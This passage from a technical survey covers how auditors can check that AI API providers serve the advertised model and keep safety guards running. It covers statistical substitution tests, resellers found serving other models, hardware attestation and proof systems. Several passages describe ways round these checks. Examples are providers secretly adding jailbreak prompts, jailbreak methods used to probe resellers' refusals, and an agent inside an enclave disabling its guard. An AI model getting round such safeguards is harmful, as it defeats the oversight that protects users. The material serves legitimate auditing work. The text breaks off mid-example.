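Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked how well such tests work when a provider tries to hide the swap. They began with quantized copies, which produce almost the same text as the original but cost less to run.

Text classifiers, programs trained to recognise a model by its style, could not distinguish an original model from its quantized copy. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 replies from each version of four models and got accuracies between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing, although earlier work had reported about 98% accuracy at telling different models apart. Asking a model to identify itself did not distinguish the versions either, because the models gave at most a family name and a developer. A provider can also prepend a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA", which made most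 models misreport even those details.

The MMD test did better on large models, but it lost power when only some of the replies came from a substituted model. The researchers mixed replies from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with replies from 8-bit quantized copies of the same models. When the copies supplied 20% of the replies, the test's power fell to about 5%. Its false-alarm rate was also 5%, so it flagged a provider making this partial swap about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

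This result is a serious problem for catching providers that cut costs, but a smaller one for checking safeguards. An 8-bit copy has nearly the same weights as the original and probably refuses nearly the same requests, although researchers have warned that quantization can weaken safety. Still, the experiment doesn't show that a provider could hide a quite different model in a fifth of its traffic.

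Cai and colleagues thought log probabilities a stronger signal than text. Some services return with each token the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it, and an auditor with her own copy of the model can compare these values with her own. But the values changed when the researchers ran the same model on different versions of the same software, or on an Nvidia A100 chip instead of an H100. Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely token, the text from commercial services never exactly matched the text from a local copy across 100 queries. A provider can also stop returning log probabilities, and in March 2025 Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. Cai and colleagues ended up favouring hardware attestation for providers willing to adopt it.

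### One ordinary question at a time

The MMD test needs several replies to the same prompt, which customers rarely request. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that sends each prompt only once and uses prompts from real ChatGPT conversations.

For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one reply from the service and 100 from her own copy of the model. She scores every reply by how far down the model's list of likely next tokens its words tend to fall, then ranks the service's reply among her own. If the models are the same, the service's reply is as likely to rank 5th as 50th or 95th, so the ranks should spread evenly over the 100 prompts. If they bunch up at one end or in the middle, something differs between the service and her copy.

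The test suits safeguard audits because it detects hidden instructions. Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that secretly adds a jailbreaking prompt to users' messages, and varied the share of requests affected from none to all. The test's power, averaged over that range, was between 0.86 and 0.90. A test that caught every provider above a rate of about 12% and none below it would have about the same average power. The test also detected fine-tuning on harmful answers within the first pass through 500 examples. Like the MMD test, it mostly failed to detect 8-bit copies.

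A trivial difference can cause an alarm. In one of their comparisons, Hugging Face's service for a Mistral model left out the space at the start of each reply. This moved every later character one place to the left, and the MMD test, which compared characters position by position, rejected the service every time. When the researchers put the space back, the rejection rate fell to 21%. The rank-based test rejected the service only 19% of the time even with the space missing.

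### Honest services differ from one another

These false alarms occur because two honest deployers can run the same weights and still produce different text. They choose different temperatures, and some forbid unlikely tokens or penalise words the model has already used. Many add a system prompt, which is instructions placed before the user's message. Deployers usually don't document these choices.

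The software and chip used to run a model can also affect its answers. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked one Qwen model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 38% on one combination of software and chip and 56% on another, enough to flip the answer at temperature zero. The probabilities differed because the systems add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. With suitable prompts, Wimbauer and colleagues could identify the software and the type of chip perfectly at temperature zero, from text alone. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) aimed to isolate the effect of the software by running the same weights on five different systems.

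An auditor who treats her own copy of the model as the only correct version will therefore accuse honest deployers. She can avoid this by testing a composite null hypothesis, that the service matches her copy under at least one legitimate configuration. Gao and colleagues had already used a version with two configurations, the weights at full precision and at half precision, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both.

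A longer list of legitimate configurations protects more of the honest deployers, but it also gives dishonest ones more room to cheat. If a configuration on the list happens to produce text like the cheaper model's, the auditor has to let the cheaper model pass.

### How API-TAIL works

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the long list while losing less power. They noticed that honest settings tend to shift all of a service's replies together, whereas a provider that mixes in another model produces a few replies that stand out from the rest. Their test adjusts for the shared shift and then counts the replies that still stand out.

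The auditor sends ordinary prompts, one reply each, and runs every reply through her own copy of the advertised model. At each token she calculates the surprisal, s = −ln p, where p is the probability her copy gives to the token that the service wrote. An unlikely token has a high surprisal. Some passages are less predictable than others, so she subtracts the surprisal that her copy would show on average at that point (H, the entropy) and scales the total by its expected variation:

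z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

The sums run over all the tokens in the reply, and σ² is the variance of the surprisal at each one. A reply that her copy might well have written scores near zero, and a score above 3 is rare.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model writes 30-token replies and chooses each token from two options, one with a 90% chance and the other with 10%. It should pick the unlikely option about three times per reply. A score above 3 requires at least eight unlikely picks, which happens in about 0.8% of genuine replies, so a batch of 200 should contain one or two.

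An honest provider might run this model at temperature 1.3 when the auditor assumes 1. The unlikely option's chance then rises from 10% to about 16%, and about 17 replies in 200 score above 3, so the provider appears to be mixing in another model.

API-TAIL avoids this mistake by fitting the temperature to the batch. It tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. In the illustration, the fitted temperature would be near 1.3, and only about one reply would score above 3. Fitting the temperature is less likely to hide a substitute model's replies, because no single temperature makes both those and the genuine replies look typical. The substitute replies do shift the fitted temperature slightly, and in one set of trials, 10% substitution moved it from 0.50 to 0.57.

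The auditor then needs a threshold for the number of odd replies. Mei and colleagues listed 16 to 19 legitimate configurations for each kind of test, simulated honest audits under each configuration, and found the number of odd replies that 95% of those audits did not exceed. They used the highest of these numbers as the threshold. It ranged from 5 to 8 replies in 200, depending on the model and the length of the replies.

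### How well API-TAIL performed

Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 commercial endpoints that they considered honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 0.069, and most had rates below 0.005. Some of the 26 may not have been honest, since the researchers relied on published details and a short probe. But a dishonest endpoint among them would have made the test's false-alarm rate look higher than it is.

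To measure how often they could detect substitution, they built cheating services by mixing real replies from cheaper models into replies from the advertised one. The figures below are for services that substituted 10% of replies, tested with 200 requests. Short replies had at most 30 tokens. Long replies had up to 400 tokens and used each provider's default settings.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Power, short replies | Power, long replies |
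|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
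| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings, a large improvement on how the earlier tests did with diluted swaps. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

Mei and colleagues ran the rank-based test and the MMD test with the same list of honest configurations and the same rule for setting thresholds. Both had zero power against the main substitutes at 10% substitution. The researchers had adapted these older tests themselves, and their main version of the MMD test used only two replies per prompt. But a separate check on Qwen with ten replies per prompt also gave zero power, even at 25% substitution. This is probably because a test so sensitive to temperature needs a very high threshold to avoid flagging any honest deployer. API-TAIL had the same problem when the researchers switched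 off its temperature fitting, with its power falling to zero in three of the four main trials.

API-TAIL fails in one setting too. It caught almost nothing when replies were long and the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served from its developer's own platform. Sending 400 requests didn't help, and power was still only 0.07 even at a 25% substitution rate. The test could detect the same release from an outside provider, so the auditor's chances depended on who hosted the substitute. A deployer could very naturally keep an older release of the same size running in the background, and that release's refusals may predate a safety fix.

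The list of honest configurations also has to cover the settings that honest deployers use. For example, a Qwen endpoint run by the model's own developer penalises repeated words. When the list omitted such penalties, the test flagged that endpoint as dishonest in 27% of audits with short replies. Including them reduced the rate to 3.5%.

Some alarms came from changes other than model substitution. Mei and colleagues had set aside ten endpoints with unusual settings, including one whose provider openly adds its own system prompt. The test flagged that endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. A deployer can put safety instructions in a system prompt, so an auditor might accuse it of swapping the model when it had only added a safeguard.

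### An audit of shadow APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how often resellers serve a different model from the one they advertise. It studied what it calls shadow APIs, services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it, and don't document where their answers come from. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested three in depth, with eight models each, for a total of 24 endpoints.

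The researchers identified the models with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends crafted questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Two services' GPT-5 endpoints matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and another service's GPT-4o-mini endpoint matched Qwen2.5-7B.

Errors in the tool can't explain most of these failures. On six endpoints that the researchers built, LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time, so fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints should have failed. The matches to specific models are less certain. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, but a reseller has little reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer paid for.

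The researchers also sent harmful requests disguised by four known jailbreaking methods, and had another model score the replies' harmfulness from 0 to 1. The resellers' scores were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the official ones. On one set of requests, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 under a method that scrambles the order of the letters, while all three resellers scored about 0.67. Under a method that encodes the request, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 officially and 0.04 at one reseller. The Gemini drop is much better evidence that something had changed, because a couple of replies among the 100 requests could account for the GPT-5-mini difference.

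Yet all three Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints passed the fingerprint check, even though they answered only about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers were running the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. This might also explain the lower harm scores, if the model no longer decoded the scrambled requests. The right model can therefore behave quite differently from how it did in the developer's safety tests.

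Zhang and colleagues treat differences in accuracy, harm scores or response times only as evidence that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the official service. They report evidence consistent with substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model. They use "deceptive model claim" for an endpoint sold under one name whose fingerprint matches another, and add that this doesn't establish what the operator intended. They also don't treat a pass as proof that the service is genuine. Their findings cover the 24 endpoints they tested, not the other 14 services.

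### What carries over to guards

Most of these tests need something trustworthy to compare the service with. The rank-based test and API-TAIL need the model's weights, which rules out Claude, GPT and Gemini unless the developer runs the test or hands over a copy. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) instead compares a reseller with a trusted endpoint, such as the developer's own. Its test detected most complete swaps among 16 models with five probes and 250 requests. It can't help when the developer's own endpoint is under suspicion.

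For a guard, the trusted version would have to be the whole system, with the same guard, model and settings. AP-Test needs only a copy of the guard because it uses prompts that only that guard should flag. If the deployer keeps the guard secret, the auditor could use an earlier sample from the same service as P, as Gao and colleagues point out. An inspector could confirm on site that the safeguards are running, collect replies from an ordinary account that day, and compare them with replies collected months later. She would detect a change without needing a copy of the guard or the model. She would then have to find out whether the deployer had removed the guard or updated the model.

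She would also have to choose prompts on which the guard acts. The model tests use everyday questions, which a guard usually lets through. If a guard blocks 1% of ordinary messages, switching it off changes about two replies in 200, too few for any of these tests to detect reliably.

Anthropic's fallback for Claude Fable 5 is a special case because the safeguard is itself a change of model. An auditor could send requests that should trigger the fallback and test whether the less capable model wrote the answers. If customers can also buy that model under its own name, the auditor can compare the answers with samples of its output instead of relying on the label Anthropic attaches to the reply.

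A guard usually acts by causing a refusal, and the model tests can't show whether a refusal came from the guard or the model. In the example with eight replies, the MMD would be 1.5 whether "Sorry" came from a new model or from a guard. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that Claude 4 Opus refused biology questions much more often than other models, and attributed this to Anthropic's classifiers rather than to the model. Someone who knew only the refusal rates could easily have attributed them to the model's training.

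An auditor can narrow down the cause by combining harmless questions with probes designed to test the guard. A guard that only blocks or passes messages doesn't change the model's answers to harmless questions. If those answers still match the reference but fewer of the probes are refused, the guard is the more likely cause. If both results have changed, the auditor can't tell a new model from a new system prompt and would have to ask the deployer.

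## The case for hardware attestation: a signed record that the guard ran

A statistical test can give an auditor reason to suspect a service, but it can't show whether the guard checked any particular reply. The test covers a batch of replies, and a deployer that skips the guard only occasionally may produce a batch that looks normal. In the earlier example of an audit with 20 prompts, a deployer that skipped the guard on one request in ten went undetected about 93% of the time.

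Advocates of remote attestation propose that the deployer send a signed record with each reply. The record ties the reply to the program that produced it, and the user can check it without a reference copy of the model or a sample of other replies. Cai and colleagues point out that the user then relies on the company that made the hardware instead of the honesty of the company that runs the service.

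*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) argues for attestation by small developers in particular. Many people now use platforms like Telegram to publish AI agents, systems that plan steps and use tools such as web search. Users know little about these developers, no auditor has everyone's trust, and few developers would open their agents to inspection because the prompts are trade secrets. A signed record lets an honest developer keep the agent private and still prove that a guard ran.

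### How remote attestation works

Attestation starts with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the machine's operator. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the version in AMD's server chips. AMD designed it assuming that the hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to run its customers' virtual machines, may be hostile. The chip encrypts the protected virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and it detects attempts to alter that memory. A small separate processor on the chip signs statements about what the virtual machine has loaded. The signing key is derived from fuses that AMD sets during manufacturing. The scheme depends on that key staying secret, and researchers have already extracted the underlying secret from some first-generation chips.

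Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written programs. Newer ones can protect a whole virtual machine, so developers can run ordinary software in them, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.)

Jin and colleagues describe the procedure for a public program f, which takes a user's message x and sometimes a secret input s, and returns a reply r = f(x, s):

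1. The deployer loads f into the TEE.
2. The hardware hashes the loaded program. This hash, m, is the measurement.
3. The program receives x, produces r, and calculates a second hash, d = Hash(x, r), which commits it to that message and that reply.
4. The hardware signs m and d together, with a key that the deployer can't extract.
5. The user checks that the signature traces back to the maker of the hardware, that m matches the measurement she gets from the published code, and that d matches the message she sent and the reply she received.

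If a deployer quietly relaxes the guard's threshold from "Medium" to "High", m changes because the settings are part of f, and the user's check fails. If the deployer edits the reply after the guard has passed it, d no longer matches. If the deployer answers from a server outside the TEE, it has no signature to send.

The hardware signs whatever value of d the program gives it, so the signature alone doesn't show that d came from a real conversation. To check that, the user, or someone she trusts, can read the source code of f and see that it hashes the message it received and the reply it sent. A program that hashed some other reply would have a different measurement m. The user also needs to be able to build the published code into exactly the file that the deployer loaded. Build tools often insert dates or folder names, and any such difference would change m, so the developer has to publish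 build steps that give everyone the same file.

Even then, the measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is trustworthy. Asad and colleagues warn that the hardware will sign the measurement of a program even if the program has a back door.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues' system, Proof-of-Guardrail, addresses the case where a developer claims to run a public guard on a private agent but might skip it, alter it or set it up wrongly. Here f is a public wrapper that contains the guard and its settings. The hardware measures the wrapper when it starts, before the developer loads the agent as the secret input s. The agent therefore doesn't affect the measurement, and the developer can keep the agent private.

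The wrapper also runs a relay inside the TEE, and the agent can reach a language model only through this relay. The relay applies the guard to every input, tool call and output, so an ordinary agent can't produce a reply that the guard hasn't checked.

A malicious agent that can run commands inside the TEE might disable the guard without changing the measurement m, which does not cover the agent. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only agents made of text, such as prompts. A developer whose agent needs custom code would presumably have to publish that code as part of the wrapper.

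#### The trials

Jin and colleagues tried the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a rented Amazon server with a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's TEE. GPT-5.1 was the main model. The two guards were Llama Guard 3, which checked for harmful content, and Loki, which picked out the factual claims in a reply and searched the web to verify them.

The researchers first tampered with a line of the guard's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the reply in another 100. The user's check caught every change. Hashes and signatures should catch such changes, so the trials mainly show that the researchers had connected the parts properly. They did not test attacks on the hardware or an agent that tried to disable the guard from inside.

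The enclave made each step take 25% to 38% longer, which Jin and colleagues attributed to encryption and to the proxies that carry network traffic in and out. Signing a record took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. On one set of prompts, a reply and its Llama Guard check together took about 2.5 seconds on average without the enclave and 3.5 seconds with the enclave and a signature. The researchers also turned off streaming, so the user saw nothing until the whole reply was ready.

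The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small machine that could run such an agent without an enclave. An enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold everything in memory, including an operating system. The difference is about $130 a month, which might deter a hobbyist but hardly a company. The ratio wouldn't apply to a large deployer, whose machines are already large.

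#### A guard outside the enclave

In the experiment, Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent each text to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies that host models, and acted on the verdict that came back. The signature therefore covered the code that made the call but not the guard's weights. If the host had substituted a cheaper model for the guard, or had returned "safe" every time, every signature would still have been valid.

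Jin and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They note that the wrapper can check the outside service's certificate to prove that the call reached the real OpenRouter, but they leave the verifier to decide whether to trust the service. Moving the guard into a TEE would close the gap, but an eight-billion-parameter guard would be slow without a protected graphics processor (GPU).

The Telegram demonstration has a smaller gap. A user asked for an attested answer on whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the bot advised against it and offered the signed document. But the hardware signed Hash(r), which leaves out the question x. A dishonest developer could save a signed reply and attach it to a different question. For example, a signed "Yes, that dose is safe" about one tablet would also pass the check under a question about twenty. The full design prevents this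 by including x in the hash.

If a guard ran inside the TEE and the signature covered both x and r, the user would know that the named guard was present for that reply, with its published settings. AP-Test can't establish any part of this with comparable certainty, even after 50 probes. But the user would learn nothing about unsigned replies, and in the demonstration the bot produced a signature only when a user asked for one or the agent judged the question important enough. She also wouldn't learn how much harm the guard catches, and Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety.

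### Guards that the deployer keeps secret

Proof-of-Guardrail needs a public guard, because the user must compute the expected measurement from published code. Like AP-Test, it therefore can't check secret guards such as Anthropic's classifiers and Microsoft's Azure filter.

A deployer could get round this by splitting the guard in two. The public wrapper would contain the code that runs the guard, and the secret weights would arrive as encrypted data once the TEE had started. The wrapper would hash the weights and settings and include the result in what the hardware signs:

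d = Hash(h_G, x, r)

Here h_G is the hash of the guard's weights and settings. Jin and colleagues did not build this version, but *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) handles a main model's secret weights in much the same way.

A user who sees the same h_G in March and in June knows that the deployer has not changed the guard in between. She cannot tell from the hash what the guard does, because a guard that blocks nothing also has a hash. Someone has to connect the hash to the guard's behaviour. If the deployer has deposited a copy of the guard with an auditor, the auditor can hash it, test it, and publish the hash with the test results. The auditor would also know when her copy was out of date, because an updated guard would have a new hash.

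### Linking an audit to the model that answers

Schnabl and colleagues went further and ran the audit itself inside a TEE, so the auditor doesn't need a copy of the model. In each of their three protocols, the TEE starts from a public software image and creates a key pair. The hardware signs the public key together with the measurement of the image. The provider checks this signature, then encrypts its model so that only that TEE can decrypt it.

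In the optional Prepare protocol, the TEE quantizes the model, and the hardware signs a statement that links the hash of the original to the hash of the quantized copy.

In the audit protocol, the provider sends its encrypted model to the TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the test and produces a single result. The hardware signs a document containing the result and the hashes of the model, code and questions, and the TEE publishes it in a public log. The auditor never sees the weights, and the provider can't prepare the model for the questions because it never sees them.

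The inference protocol serves ordinary users. The TEE fetches the audit document from the log, loads the provider's model, and stops if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the document. It then sends each reply with a signed statement linking the model, prompt, reply and audit result R, so a user can confirm that R belongs to the model that answered her. The hash check also catches honest mistakes, such as an engineer deploying the wrong version.

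Schnabl and colleagues tested their protocols on main models, but the same protocols would suit a guard. An auditor could score a guard on a set of harmful and harmless prompts, and a user could then confirm that the same guard had screened her message. Both the guard and the prompts could stay secret.

In the Prepare protocol, the signed link shows only that the TEE made the compressed copy from the full model, not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues propose that a provider could audit the compressed copy and deploy the full model, with the link as evidence that the audit is a valid approximation. In their trials with Llama-3.1-8B, the compressed copy in the enclave answered 51.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision version on a GPU. The two versions' rates of toxic output were closer, at 2.4% and 2.6%. Some of the accuracy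 gap came from a difference in how much text the two could take in at once. Still, an auditor checking refusals would want to test the version that users get.

#### What the audits cost

The headline cost in *Attestable Audits* is too low. In the introduction and the conclusion, Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of running the benchmarks in their enclave at 21.7 times that of a GPU. Their own table of results gives these prices:

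| Setup | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary server, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Ordinary server, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

By these figures, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The ratio of 21.7 compares the ordinary four-core server with the GPU ($2.61 against $0.12), and the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as that server. So most of the expense comes from running a language model without a GPU, which Amazon's enclave technology requires. The enclave is also far too slow for a chat service, since at 1.84 tokens a second a 400-token reply would take more than three and a half minutes.

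Schnabl and colleagues expected that a TEE with a GPU might reduce the overhead to about five times, but later measurements were far lower.

### Attesting how a model was trained

A wrapper around a model can show that a filter ran, but refusal training happens earlier and changes the weights. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to attest to that training too. Its system runs an operation such as fine-tuning, evaluation or a chat session inside a TEE that combines an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The hardware then signs the name of the operation, hashes of its inputs and outputs, and a challenge, which is a value supplied by whoever requested the record. A fresh challenge shows that nobody has reused an old signature.

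The record for fine-tuning contains the hashes of the starting model, the training data and the finished model. The record for a chat reply contains the hashes of the question, the conversation so far, the model and the reply. The finished model's hash appears in both records, so a verifier can link them. A deployer could therefore show that the model answering a user had undergone refusal training on a dataset that an auditor had examined, without publishing the model or the data. If the deployer later retrained the model to refuse less, its hash would no longer match the one in the fine-tuning record, but a match doesn't show that the refusal training worked.

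Training data posed a particular difficulty. A large dataset doesn't fit into the TEE's protected memory, so it sits on an ordinary disk, where the operator could alter it after the system had hashed it. Training programs also read records in random order, and an ordinary hash depends on the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record at the moment the program reads it, turn the hash into a number, and multiply the numbers together:

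MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

Here h(b) is the number for record b, and M_b is how many times the program read it. Multiplication gives the same product in any order. For example, if three records give 3, 5 and 7, and the system keeps only the remainder after dividing their product by 11, the result is 6 regardless of the order. The real system uses an enormous prime number instead of 11. It also attaches each record's position before hashing, so the operator can't supply record 9 when the program requests record 4.

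Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations. For two jobs that read datasets from disk, the overhead was 38% and 43% of the total running time, so one took 60% longer than it did without the measurements (379 seconds instead of 236) and the other 74% longer (577 minutes instead of 332). When the data fitted into protected memory, the overhead was below half a percent. All these figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself, because the comparison runs also took place inside one.

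### The cost on current GPUs

Cai and colleagues measured the overhead of the TEE itself by running Llama-3-8B on one H100 with and without protection. Asad and Grunseid (2026) made the same comparison on Nvidia's newer B200 chips in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, using one machine and changing only the protection.

| Source | Hardware | Workload | Cost of protection |
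|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | one H100 | 8-billion-parameter model, 64 requests at once | 2.9% of throughput |
| Cai and colleagues | one H100 | same model, one request at a time | 15.4% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200 | software as shipped | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200 | same workload, patched software | under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | four B200s | 229-billion-parameter model | about 1.5% |
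| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s | same model | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s | training | 10–13% |

Commercial services handle many requests at once, so Cai and colleagues consider the figure for 64 requests the relevant one. Replies would also begin 6 milliseconds later with one request and 11 milliseconds later with 64 at once.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and have an interest in reporting small slowdowns, but they also publish and explain their unfavorable results. Protection slows communication and leaves calculation almost unaffected. Each instruction that the main processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it has to cross an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions for each step of text generation, a step took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When the researchers bundled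 all the instructions into one, the step took only 4% longer. A deployer can therefore remove most of that delay with better software, but not the delay from encrypting traffic between GPUs that share a model.

A guard's overhead might be higher than the lowest of these figures. A guard reads a whole message and writes a verdict of a word or two, and Asad and Grunseid found some of the highest overheads in work with heavy reading and short outputs. However, they trace the overhead of reading mainly to traffic between GPUs, and a guard as small as Llama Guard 3 fits on one GPU. Neither team measured a guard.

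Neither team reported how long a signature takes. On Chantasantitam and colleagues' machine, a signature took between 0.8 and 1.1 seconds, which would be a long wait on every chat message. A deployer could avoid most of this delay by having the hardware sign a new key once, when the server starts, and letting the measured program sign each reply with that key.

### What companies attest today

Apple built the deployed system closest to what an auditor of safeguards would want, though it built it for privacy. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the service of that name, introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple records the measurement of every production release in a transparency log, a public list from which nobody can remove an entry without detection. Before a device sends a request, it checks the server's attested measurement against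 the log and encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed release can read it.

This check happens automatically for every user, whereas the Telegram bot left it to users who thought to ask. The log also makes it harder for a deployer to treat people differently, because it would have to publicly list any build that left out the guard for favoured customers. Apple also sends requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, so that nobody can steer a chosen person's requests to a particular server.

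Apple promises to publish each software release within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if an update comes out. People's phones may therefore trust and use a release for up to three months before outside researchers can inspect it. The log would at least show afterwards what had been running.

Apple guarantees that its servers use people's data only to answer their requests and then delete it, and that its staff can't read it. These guarantees don't mention a safety guard, but the method would work for one, because if Apple removed a guard from the software, the measurement would change and the log would need a new entry.

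A company no longer has to own the data centre to offer this kind of attestation. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published on 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it would run new workloads on Google Cloud, extending the service's privacy commitments to other companies' data centres for the first time. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that the core security model stays the same. To supplement the signatures, Apple (2026) published a report from the accountants Ernst & Young, who examined its controls over how it sets up Private Cloud Compute servers in the year to April 2026.

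Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) covers the same technology and sets out design principles for a service that protects users' data, the model's weights, or both. Attestation would let the model's owner confirm that only approved software can access the weights. It could also let users confirm that the software reading their messages is the real AI system, although the paper treats this as optional. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, also describes the aims as securing weights and protecting users' privacy.

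Other companies offer attestation for similar reasons. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) presents Google's system as a way to protect personal data that an AI remembers across a user's devices. Google Cloud supplies software that lets an app confirm what a server is running before sending it a prompt. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product that has its evidence checked by an Intel service, so that customers can see the result before they send any data. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on the first Google-designed AI chip to offer confidential inference.

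None of these companies describes attesting a safety guard to outsiders. A customer gets good evidence that others can't read her messages, but none that a guard screens them. Some other deployer may already attest a guard, but among these systems only the prototype by Jin and colleagues does, and its guard runs outside the enclave.

Frontier deployers may buy the necessary hardware anyway. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues that AI companies want attested servers for their own purposes, because a subpoena can't obtain users' queries from them and a thief would have to break the hardware's protection to get the model weights. It predicts that such servers will become the default. To attest a guard as well, a deployer would have to include it in the measured software, publish its hash or give the hash to an auditor, and give users an app that rejects unsigned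 replies. Cai and colleagues think the main barrier is whether providers are willing, since attestation also requires them to open parts of their software to inspection.

Some safeguards would not fit a system built for privacy. Apple's servers don't retain a conversation after responding, but Anthropic needs stored traffic to search for attacks spread across many requests. A deployer that copied Apple's design could attest a guard that checks each message, but it would have to give up monitoring across requests or find a way to keep the records inside the TEE.

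## The case for checking the computation: zero-knowledge proofs and re-running

An auditor who accepts a hardware signature has to trust the company that made the chip. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that this means trusting the vendor's root keys, firmware and defences against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. People who share this worry would rather check the guard's computation directly. The deployer can supply a mathematical proof that the guard gave a particular verdict, or a verifier with a copy of the guard can rerun it on the same text.

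In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) prefers cryptographic proofs to re-running, because only proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions alone and let anyone check them later without the weights. Re-running takes far less computation, but the verifier needs the weights and the text.

### How to prove a guard's verdict

For a guard G, the deployer would prove this statement:

There are weights W such that Commit(W) = C and G(W, t) = v.

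C is a commitment that the deployer has published, t is the text, and v is the verdict. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing about W except that the statement is true.

In Sable, Solberg's system, C comes from a tree of hashes. A program cuts the encoded weights into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes those hashes together until only one is left at the top of the tree. Changing one weight changes C. The deployer can later reveal a single piece, along with the few hashes that link it to C.

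Next, the deployer turns the guard's calculation into equations over whole numbers. Suppose one step multiplies the inputs 5 and 4 by the weights 3 and −2, adds the results to get s = 7, then divides by 4 and rounds to get y = 2. The first equation is s = 3·5 − 2·4. The division and rounding become s + 2 = 4y + r, with r between 0 and 3, and the only solution is y = 2, r = 1. For functions such as the exponential, the deployer proves that each input and output appear together in a fixed public table.

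Proof systems work with remainders after division by a prime number, which is about two billion in Sable. An equation can therefore hold for the remainders and still be false. If the prime were 11, a cheat could pass off 18 as 7. Solberg prevents this by keeping the size of every intermediate value below the prime.

A guard with eight billion weights needs about eight trillion multiplications to read 1,000 tokens, and a verifier who checked every equation would be redoing the work. The sumcheck protocol, which Sable uses throughout, avoids this. Suppose the deployer claims that g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy adds up to 9 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1:

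1. The deployer sends the line 7x + 1, as the sum of g over both values of y. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 9.
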